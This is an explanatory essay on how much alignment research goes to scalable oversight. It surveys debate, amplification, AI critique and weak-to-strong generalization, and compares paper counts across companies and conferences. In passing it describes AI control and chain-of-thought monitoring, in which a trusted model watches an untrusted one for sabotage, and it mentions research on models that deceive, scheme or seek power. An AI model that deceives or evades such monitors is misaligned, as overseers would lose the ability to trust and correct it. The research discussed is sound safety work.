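# How Much of AI Alignment Research Goes to Scalable Oversight: Measuring the Share, 2022–2026

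## What scalable oversight is and what a share of effort means

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It covers methods that let people, often with help from AI, supervise AI systems whose outputs they cannot reliably judge alone. The phrase dates from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and its meaning has since changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two meanings. Amodei and colleagues used the phrase for making good use of limited human supervision during training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

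*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that hands a programmer a million lines of very complicated code to approve. The programmer can run the code and see whether it crashes, but cannot tell with confidence whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to execute. A wrong approval also does damage beyond that program, because companies train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly, so a rater who misses a flaw rewards it.

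Even very long work can be easy to oversee if a machine can check it. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of the main community library of such proofs. Nobody has to read it all, and Anthropic also lists two independent external checkers. A person still has to confirm that the statement proved is the intended theorem, but that means checking only a page or so. Most software has no equivalent test of whether it does what was asked. Neither does economic policy or the security of a large computer network, two of the tasks that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes as "beyond human scale".

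The volume of AI output is already a problem for human oversight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that there will be too much code for humans to review long before it exceeds experts' understanding. They quote one OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

### The main approaches

Most of the approaches share a bet that checking work is easier than doing it, or at least that researchers can make it so.

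Debate is the best-known scalable oversight method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. In one example, the agents debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, not every consideration, and relies on each agent to attack the other's weakest point. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

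They also analyzed an idealized version that replaces the human with a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation. Judging answers directly, that judge can settle problems in the class NP, where a proposed solution is easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger. In their only experiment, agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, and competition between the agents raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

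*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a full safety argument would need, including the claim that good play in the debate game implies a mostly honest system. It also lists the open problems that would have to be solved to complete the argument.

Another approach is *task decomposition*. In Christiano and colleagues' version, called iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the person and copies working together, which makes it a somewhat better assistant for the next round. They tested this on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions,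 while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments could not show whether people can split up messy real-world work this way.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a closely related method, *recursive reward modelling*, in which the user trains a chain of agents and each agent helps the user evaluate the next. For instance, before training an agent to write research papers, the user would train another to check that the experiments ran correctly and that the text reflects the results. Leike and colleagues class the method as an instance of iterated amplification. They leave open what seems like the most important question, whether small mistakes by an early agent would grow along the chain.

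*AI-assisted critique* is the approach with the most direct experimental support. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who had this help found about 50% more flaws. However, the models' ability to write critiques did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell good answers from bad, so a large model may still detect flaws that its critiques do not state. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code with naturally occurring errors, and evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but teams of a person and a critic model reported fewer of these than the model alone while catching about as many real bugs.

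*Weak-to-strong generalization* drops the idea of improving the supervisor. Burns and colleagues, who worked in OpenAI's Superalignment team, asked what happens when a strong model learns from a supervisor that is simply worse than it is. A weak model stood in for the human. It labelled the data, mistakes included, and a strong model trained on those labels. They scored the result as

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak),

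where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the bad labels cost nothing. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, plain training typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. An added term that favours confident predictions took this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on the task closest to real alignment training, which was predicting human preferences between ChatGPT's answers.

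Researchers also needed a way to compare these methods while no model broadly exceeded people. Bowman and colleagues used "sandwiching", in which ordinary people work with a model on a task where it outperforms them but not experts, and researchers score the outcome by expert standards. In their first trial, participants with an unreliable chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The result is encouraging for a very simple method, though the questions were multiple-choice.

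Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab running scalable oversight protocols in production. If they are right, counting effort on these methods currently means counting research.

### Control, interpretability and evaluations

An *agenda* is a line of research with a shared aim. Three others compete with oversight for the same people and money.

- *AI control* is research on keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned, for example by having a trusted model watch an untrusted one and block suspicious actions.
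- *Interpretability* is research on what a model computes internally.
- *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, which developers and governments use to judge its risk.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) clearly separates the first of these from oversight, which it calls "amplified oversight". Amplified oversight helps build an aligned model, while monitoring and access control limit the harm if the model turns out misaligned anyway. Interpretability can strengthen both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, instead defines "control" as monitoring any finished system and intervening where needed. It treats scalable oversight as a topic within the control chapter, so a count by chapter headings would include no oversight.

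Real projects also span categories. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) presented monitoring that text as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and the control specialists at Redwood Research all contributed to the paper, since the written reasoning has several uses. An overseer can use it to judge an answer that is too hard to check directly, and a control researcher can scan it for signs of sabotage before the model acts. It is also evidence, if sometimes unfaithful, of how the model reached its answer, which brings monitoring close to interpretability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) added an evaluation, in which a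 language model scores whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output.

Such a project is hard to place in a count. *The Missing Layer* (2026) points out that taxonomies of safety work usually sort along a single axis, typically technical method or type of failure. A method that serves several aims then fits in more than one category, or in none very well. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, dealt with this by giving each paper the one label that fit best. This keeps the total at 100% but hides the overlap.

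### The share, and what has to be fixed first

The share itself is simple:

oversight's share = effort on scalable oversight ÷ total alignment effort.

Nobody can observe effort directly, so every estimate relies on a *proxy*, something countable such as papers, staff or dollars. Anyone calculating the share must first choose a unit of effort, a population of researchers, a period and a definition of scalable oversight.

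Scalable oversight's share of alignment research can have several correct values, depending on how it is measured. In an invented lab of 20 alignment researchers, three work on debate, five on ordinary RLHF and twelve on other agendas. Debate's share is 15% by headcount. If the debate team spent the year on one long paper and the lab published 25 in total, its share is 4% by papers. Including a neighbouring institute where 20 people all do interpretability lowers the headcount share to 7.5%. If the debate team joined in July, its share in June was 0%. If RLHF also counts as oversight, the original lab's share is 40% by headcount.

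The last of those choices divides the literature most. From here on, the *narrow definition* counts only work on supervising systems that exceed their overseers, such as debate or weak-to-strong generalization. The *broad definition* adds ordinary training from human or AI feedback. A 2025 taxonomy of technical safety research by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) comes close to the narrow definition. It lists debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalization under scalable oversight. It puts RLHF under "value learning", along with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model gives feedback based on written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), however, reviews Constitutional AI as part of scalable oversight. Delaney and colleagues go further and put RLHF and debate in one category, "enhancing human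 feedback".

Whether weak-to-strong generalization belongs even in the narrow definition is disputed. Burns and colleagues contrasted their work on it with scalable oversight. In their view, scalable oversight improves human supervision, while weak-to-strong generalization tries to get past the limits of that supervision. The CHAI taxonomy still counts it as scalable oversight, and so does the narrow definition here, because it studies supervisors weaker than the systems they supervise.

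Oversight's share also depends on how the denominator is defined, since a broader one lowers the share even if the amount of oversight work stays the same. Delaney and colleagues, for example, measured shares of "safe AI development", which they describe as broader than alignment because it also includes the risk of large-scale misuse.

### Why people want the number

Funders have the clearest reason to want the share measured. Delaney and colleagues point out that a foundation or government that ignores what AI companies already do may pay for the same work twice. It might also prefer to fund different approaches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also aims to inform research funding. Researchers choosing a topic can use the share as a rough guide to which areas are already crowded.

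The share of effort is a poor guide to whether oversight gets too much or too little. Delaney and colleagues say that their counts cannot identify good funding opportunities on their own. A funder would also need to know how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm, and which institutions are well placed to pursue it. RLHF began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so a large share under a broad definition of oversight may partly reflect ordinary commercial product development.

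People who agree on the share could still disagree about what it should be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that if AI systems take over alignment research, much of their work will be fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and undetected errors could lead to the release of a misaligned system. On that view, weak oversight undermines the other agendas too, which is a reason to want more oversight research. The Singapore document warns that oversight techniques are not useful only for safety, and that they may add to the risk if developers use them to push capabilities past what people can monitor. Choosing between these positions requires judging how well the methods work and who will use them, which counts of papers or staff don't measure.

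A type of research can take up a smaller share of effort even as more people work on it. If the invented lab's debate team grew from three people to six while its total staff grew from 20 to 60, debate's share would drop from 15% to 10%.

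## Counting the papers that AI companies publish

The companies that build the most capable models also do a lot of research on supervising them, and their papers are easy to find. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues published the count most relevant to oversight. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024, so it is now a historical baseline.

### How the count worked

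The researchers first drew up 11 categories of safety research, using existing agendas and taxonomies and advice from experts. They then searched the three companies' websites by hand and used a program to search the preprint server arXiv for papers with safety-related words in the title. A paper qualified if it was relevant to safe AI development and either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who gave one of the companies as an affiliation. The researchers judged relevance from the title and abstract, reading further when in doubt.

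Under these rules, the count would leave out a paper that a university student wrote with ten OpenAI co-authors, unless OpenAI put it on its website. It also omits papers that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, published before Google merged it with DeepMind in April 2023.

Once each paper had its single label, a language model checked the sorting, and the researchers changed some labels as a result.

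An error in their code left the first version of the study with only 61 papers. The corrected version has 80.

| Category | First version (61 papers) | Corrected version (80 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 (34%) | 31 (39%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 (28%) | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | 8 (13%) | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | 7 (11%) | 9 (11%) |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
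| Honest AI | 2 (3%) | 3 (4%) |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0 |

Robustness research is work on keeping models well behaved on unusual or hostile inputs. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Model organisms are simple models that researchers make misaligned in order to study them.

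The correction affects human feedback most, because 10 of the 19 missing papers belonged there. Its lead over interpretability grew from four papers, which looks close to a tie, to twelve. Unlearning went from no papers to two, so a zero in a dataset this small can easily be an accident. The 34% figure is out of date because it comes from the faulty count. The corrected text still uses that count in one place, where it credits Anthropic with 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, although there are now 19.

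### What the largest category contains

The 39% covers more than scalable oversight. Delaney and colleagues define the category as better ways of using human preferences in training when people might struggle to give adequate feedback. That sounds a lot like scalable oversight, but the category includes RLHF, which companies already use in their products, as well as debate and iterated amplification, which are mostly not ready for use. It also includes training from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization.

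Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), on the forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, complained there that the category was so broad that it covered "basically any post-training paper" that mentioned aligning something. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. If Conmy is right, a good part of the 31 papers could be ordinary product work.

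The published totals do not split the 31 papers by technique. At least one fits the narrow definition: Oscar Delaney replied to Conmy that the team had put a paper on prover-verifier games, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check, in the human feedback category. Other papers that fit the definition could have been placed in different categories. For instance, the study discusses a form of task decomposition under honest AI. Still, 39% is probably close to the highest possible share under the narrow definition, and the true figure may be far lower.

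The study's analysis of incentives supports the same conclusion. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the techniques closest to RLHF, because these become useful sooner than methods that still need years of research. This is a reasonable argument about what companies would want to do, but it can't replace sorting the 31 papers one by one.

### Papers the search missed

Conmy also found gaps in the count's coverage of interpretability, the part of the field he knew best. He named three DeepMind papers that it had missed, and two more that would belong if the study defined interpretability as broadly as human feedback. He also named two DeepMind blog posts that he considered as good as Anthropic's Circuits Updates, a series of research notes that the study had counted as papers.

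Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the keywords in their titles and no link on DeepMind's website. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add them, because patching the list for one company would make the comparison between companies inconsistent. Anthropic called its research notes papers on its website, while DeepMind did not call its posts papers, and the team preferred to defer to each company.

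That rule is defensible, but it lets a website's labels affect the result. If all seven of Conmy's items went into the corrected count, interpretability would rise from 24% to 30% and human feedback would fall from 39% to 36%, shrinking the gap from 15 percentage points to 6. That change would come from one specialist checking one company's output in one category. A similar check of human feedback might well find missing papers too, which would push the shares back.

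The zeros at the bottom of the table are also less informative than they look. DeepMind had published work on multi-agent safety, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate. The search missed this work because some papers had a first author from outside DeepMind, and a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no safety keyword. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their zero for multi-agent safety understates what companies were doing.

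The count of zero control papers probably reflects how new the agenda was. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, and it came from outside the three companies. That paper uses a trusted model to screen another model's code. Delaney and colleagues note that this is technically similar to earlier work in which models help people evaluate other models, which belongs under human feedback. So the companies may have done research before the label existed that would later have been counted as control.

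Greenblatt commented under Stein-Perlman's post that counting papers would not be a good strategy, and that research outside the labs had probably produced more total safety progress, adjusted for quality. Stein-Perlman called paper counts crude but said they were the state of the art for comparing companies' safety output, aside from asking friends for their impressions.

### Safety's share of company research

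Two later counts are easy to confuse with this one, but they measure the share of companies' research that is about safety, not the share of safety research that is about oversight.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them, about 12%, as safety and reliability research. The 12% figure combines five companies (the original three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities, and the universities account for about two-thirds of the safety papers.

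Strauss and colleagues list 383 company papers on safety and reliability and 2,157 on "all generative AI". Safety's share would be 18% if the 2,157 included the safety papers, but their figures for companies and universities add up to 9,439 only if it leaves them out. The company total is then 2,540, and safety's share is 15%. This is closer to the 16% that they report for companies after adjusting for authorship, compared with 12% for universities.

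Their eight categories don't include oversight. The closest is alignment, which covers RLHF and training from AI feedback but also deception and power-seeking. A paper on debate would probably go there, or under testing and evaluation if it was mainly a benchmark. They found that company research was increasingly concentrated in these two categories, but this doesn't show whether oversight research was growing within them.

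Multiplying 39% by 16% to get oversight's share of everything companies publish would also be a mistake, because Strauss and colleagues count work on bias, privacy and policy as safety research, and most of that falls outside the earlier study. They say their results broadly confirm the earlier study's findings, but they reused its lists of OpenAI and Anthropic papers to build their dataset, so the agreement is weaker evidence for those two companies.

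Dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions improves on simple counting. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Across the five companies, this reduces the 383 safety papers to 255. It is a fair way to divide credit, but it does not measure effort. A short note and a two-year project each count as one paper if all their authors work at the same company.

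Weighting papers by citations to solve that problem creates another, because a single missing record can change the result substantially. Strauss and colleagues noticed that an OpenAI paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with 13,000 citations, seemed to be missing from their data. The OpenAI research they did have totaled 17,709 citations. The broad definition of oversight includes RLHF, so an estimate of oversight's share under that definition would be too low if it used these citations.

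The other count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), is smaller and rougher. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, up to 2025. The author used Google's Gemini model to classify each as safety research or not from its title alone, then used a statistical model to estimate how each company's safety share changed over time. OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's clearly fell, which surprised the author, given the company's reputation for safety.

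Titles are weak evidence of what a paper is about. The full title of OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization includes "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision", so a reader who didn't know the paper might reasonably classify it as capabilities research. The sources also differ, and the author points out that adding a paper to DeepMind's index is not like putting a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does.

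*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that safety's share of Anthropic's posts may have fallen because people working on products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, started to post more while safety research held steady. Anthropic also publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count appears to have left out. Whatever the cause, we can learn little about oversight from the trend, because a company could halve safety's share of its posts while doubling oversight's share of its safety research.

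### Research that companies do not publish

Counting papers misses whatever a company keeps to itself, which Delaney and colleagues call potentially a significant limitation of their study. They give several good reasons for companies to keep some safety research private. Some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it helps competitors. Sharing it with foreign governments may have implications for national security. Sometimes a team doesn't want the trouble of writing a paper.

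Unpublished research distorts oversight's measured share only if companies withhold a larger proportion of some kinds of research than others, which they probably do. Delaney and colleagues think that robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because describing a defence can help an attacker get round it, while interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish. If the three companies had withheld one robustness paper for each one they published, and nothing else, the total would be 90 papers and human feedback's share would be 34% instead of 39%.

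For human feedback itself, the direction of the bias is hard to determine. The commercial value of RLHF gives companies a reason both to invest in it and to hide their best methods. If they do hide them, the 31 papers understate how much of this work was done. Debate is too far from being a product to reveal much to competitors, so published papers may give a fuller picture of it than of RLHF, which would make narrow oversight look like a larger part of the category than it is. To make up for the missing research, Delaney and colleagues looked at how each type of work affects a company's reputation, its regulatory burden and the usefulness of its models. This can suggest where hidden work is likely, but not how much there is.

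AI companies may also have become more secretive over time. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to keep a competitive edge, and they add that DeepMind was shifting from pure research to developing Gemini, Google's main AI product. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at DeepMind said resources and permission to publish had become harder to get. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the *Financial Times* report. A fall in published oversight papers could therefore reflect stricter publication rules rather than less research.

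### Findings in system cards

Other findings are public but do not appear in papers. Companies release many new models with a *system card*, a document that describes the model and the safety tests it went through. The 2024 study counted only papers, and Strauss and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards. Leaving them out probably undercounts evaluations the most, since companies report much of their testing for dangerous capabilities in system cards. The 2024 study's 11% for evaluations is therefore likely too low, and the other categories' shares too high.

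The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence, combining system cards and research papers with a company survey that can reveal unpublished practices. Five of the nine companies in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the survey. A panel of seven experts then graded each company in six areas. The title-based count recommends the index as a much better version of the same exercise.

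The Future of Life Institute grades companies on "existential safety", with technical safety research as one of four indicators, alongside a company's overall strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade in that area, a D+. The grade may well be a better guide than a paper count to how seriously a company takes safety, but it doesn't measure the share of research that goes to scalable oversight. A company could earn the same grade whether most of its safety researchers worked on debate or none did.

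Nobody appears to have published a count of company papers by agenda for 2025 or 2026, so the forecasts from 2024 are largely untested. Delaney and colleagues mostly saw no reason why research in their four largest categories, which include human feedback, would decline much. They also thought companies would probably take up research on AI control if researchers elsewhere showed it was promising.

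## Counting papers, tracks and workshops at machine learning conferences

University researchers wrote about two-thirds of the safety papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, so a count of company papers misses much of the field. Conferences are a better place to look for academic work because machine learning researchers mostly publish there rather than in journals. The three main ones are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

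### How the classification worked

A 2026 project classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point rubric.

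This search was broader than Delaney and colleagues' because a paper could be included without a safety keyword in its title or a link on a company's website. The project also published its prompts and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check those labels.

| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
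| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
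| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed agents reason and behave.

### What the 7% covers

Scalable oversight ranks sixth among safety topics, with about one in 14 safety papers and 0.3% of all papers the conferences accepted. Interpretability has four times as many papers as scalable oversight.

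Because alignment training has its own subdomain, the 7.0% is much closer to the narrow definition than Delaney and colleagues' 39% was. The two subdomains together contain 621 papers, or 26.7%, which is a rough figure for the broad definition. It could be too high, because alignment training may include methods that use no human or AI feedback. It could also be too low, because a lot of work on RLHF may not have been placed in the safety class. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes RLHF as having "dissolved into mainstream ML", and its proxy count of RLHF preprints rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A classifier will reasonably label an abstract about better chatbot training as general capabilities. If 500 such papers moved into the safety class, the broad share would rise to 40%, about what Delaney and colleagues found at the companies, and the narrow share would drop to 5.8%.

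The comparison with other agendas also depends on how subdomains are grouped. The evaluations row covers only tests for dangerous capabilities and accounts for 2.4%. Red-teaming also tests what a model tends to do, and including it raises evaluations to 14.6%, twice oversight's share. Control has only nine papers, but many control methods rely on monitoring, which the project classifies separately. Control and monitoring together account for 2.7%. Oversight has a larger share than control with or without monitoring, but it is ahead of evaluations only if red-teaming is counted separately.

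Oversight's share also depends on which papers count as safety research. A third of the safety papers (783) are about adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards, which mostly involve attacking models and defending them. If these papers are counted as security research instead, oversight makes up 10.6% of the remaining papers.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes alignment research as having split into two largely parallel tracks. The safety track is concerned with more capable systems, deception and existential risk, and the ethics track with present harms and social bias. The conference project puts ethics and fairness in a separate class, so its denominator includes only the safety track. Including both tracks would make oversight's share smaller.

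The project's researchers acknowledge that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. This matters particularly for interpretability, because explainable AI, which also tries to show why a model gave an answer, is in a different class. If the classifier counted more explainable AI work as safety, oversight would fall further behind interpretability.

### Eight years in one total

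| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 2,113 (91%) date from 2024 to 2026, so the subdomain totals mostly describe those three years, though they nominally cover eight. Oversight's share of the safety papers from those three years is at most 7.8%, which assumes that all 164 oversight papers date from then. If oversight had made up a fifth of the 215 earlier papers, its share since 2024 would be 5.7%. So 7% is a fair summary of the recent period as a whole.

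The pooled table cannot show whether oversight's share rose or fell within that period. If the share was 10% in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 6% in 2026, those three years would account for about 156 papers, leaving eight for the years before. If it was instead 4%, 6% and 9%, they would account for about 149, leaving 15. Both possibilities fit the published total, but they have opposite implications for whether the field was losing interest in oversight.

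The project does describe some changes in words. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and work on scheming and deception grew from almost nothing, which lowered the shares of older areas.

The growth in safety papers also affects the number of oversight papers more than most changes in share do. If oversight had stayed at 7% of safety papers, the three conferences would have accepted about three oversight papers in 2022 and 70 in 2026. A researcher following the topic would have rightly felt that the number of papers was growing quickly, even though their share had not changed.

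### Submission areas

A second way to count papers is by the subject area that authors choose when they submit to one of these conferences. This method needs no language model, but the areas don't match the agendas well.

ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists 20 topics. Among areas of alignment research, interpretability comes closest to having its own topic, "visualization or interpretation of learned representations". Many evaluation papers would fit under "datasets and benchmarks", and safety shares a topic with fairness and privacy. The list does not mention oversight, control or alignment. For 2027, ICLR added sparse coding to one of the topics and made no other changes. ICML has a single area for trustworthy machine learning, with examples that include interpretability, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy.

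Evaluations have the most formal recognition. NeurIPS (2026) has an Evaluations & Datasets Track alongside its main track. The classification project describes its data as main-conference papers. If that excludes separate tracks like this one, the project undercounts evaluations and slightly overstates the share of every other topic, including oversight.

The areas that authors choose for their papers are a poor guide to content. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a dataset that lists the area of each accepted ICML 2026 paper. One paper on aligning language models with conflicting objectives has "AI Safety" among its keywords, but its area is large language models. The safety area includes papers on a method for detecting AI-generated images and on an attack that makes models hallucinate, a subject that the classification project would probably put under truthfulness.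 Counting papers in ICML's safety area would therefore miss some alignment research and include a good deal of other work.

Oversight papers are harder to classify than most because no submission area obviously fits them. A paper on debate could reasonably go under language models, reinforcement learning or societal considerations. Working out oversight's share from submission areas therefore requires reading the papers.

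Independent trackers of safety research have had to invent their own categories, which also differ. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort safety papers, has tagged papers from NeurIPS and ICLR 2025. Its ten areas include AI control, RLHF, mechanistic interpretability and evaluations, but not scalable oversight. It also has 52 narrower tags. A count by area would put oversight's share at zero whatever the papers covered, as would a count by the Singapore document's chapters. Control has its own area on the website, whereas the nine control papers in the other project would be easy to overlook.

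### Workshops

A workshop is a meeting, usually a day long, that researchers propose on a topic of their choice and hold alongside the main conference. A new topic can get a workshop sooner than it can be added to the conference's list of areas, so workshops might reveal an agenda that has grown too recently to have an area.

Workshop titles provide very little information about oversight research. The three conferences selected 186 workshops in 2026, and none has scalable oversight or AI control in its title. Five have "interpretability" in theirs, including Mechanistic Interpretability, whose series also ran at NeurIPS as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025). The NeurIPS (2026) list has another four with "evaluation" in their titles. A few titles on that list are close to oversight, such as "Who Verifies the Agents?" and "Can We Trust the Judge?", which is about building reliable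 evaluation for language models.

Workshops on other subjects also include oversight techniques. An April 2026 ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves, listed weak-to-strong generalization among its methods, as a way to make models stronger rather than to study supervision. Because an abstract can present the same technique as either safety or capabilities research, a classifier that reads only abstracts will split the work between the two categories. The count of 164 may therefore miss some papers that fit the narrow definition.

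Keyword searches have the opposite problem because they include unrelated papers. ICLR also had a workshop called Representational Alignment, about how similar the internal representations of AI systems and brains are. Its organizers counted 688 papers on this topic submitted to ICLR 2026, up from 443 the year before. The topic has little to do with making AI systems behave as people intend, but a search for "alignment" would find many of these papers.

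The number of workshops on a topic is also a bad measure of how many people work on it, because organizers deliberately balance topics when they select workshops. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, describe choosing 44 workshops from 247 proposals. They cut the list to about 70 that they thought would all have made great workshops, then grouped these by topic and compared them side by side. At least 60 of the original proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and they accepted only a handful of those to leave room for other subjects. They admit that some of the final decisions reflected their personal taste. NeurIPS, which chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, also aimed for a balance between research areas.

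Under rules like these, a popular topic gets fewer workshops than its popularity would suggest, and a small topic with a good proposal can get as many as a large one. The conferences announce only the workshops they accept, so the lack of an oversight workshop could mean either that nobody proposed one or that someone did and lost to a better-organized team.

A count that combined main-conference and workshop papers could include the same interpretability paper twice. According to the call for papers in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomes papers that ICML has already accepted for its main conference and papers still under review at NeurIPS. The workshop is non-archival, so presenting there doesn't count as publication.

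Oversight researchers meet outside the official conference programme, at a series of alignment workshops that the research organization FAR.AI runs. Some of these workshops, such as the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* on 1–2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS, are timed to coincide with the big conferences. The page for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists scalable oversight as one of the series' five typical core topics, along with evaluations, interpretability, robustness and governance. This is decent evidence that people in the field see oversight as a main agenda, but the list doesn't show whether oversight takes up a fifth of the programme or a single talk.

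### Work that arrives late or never

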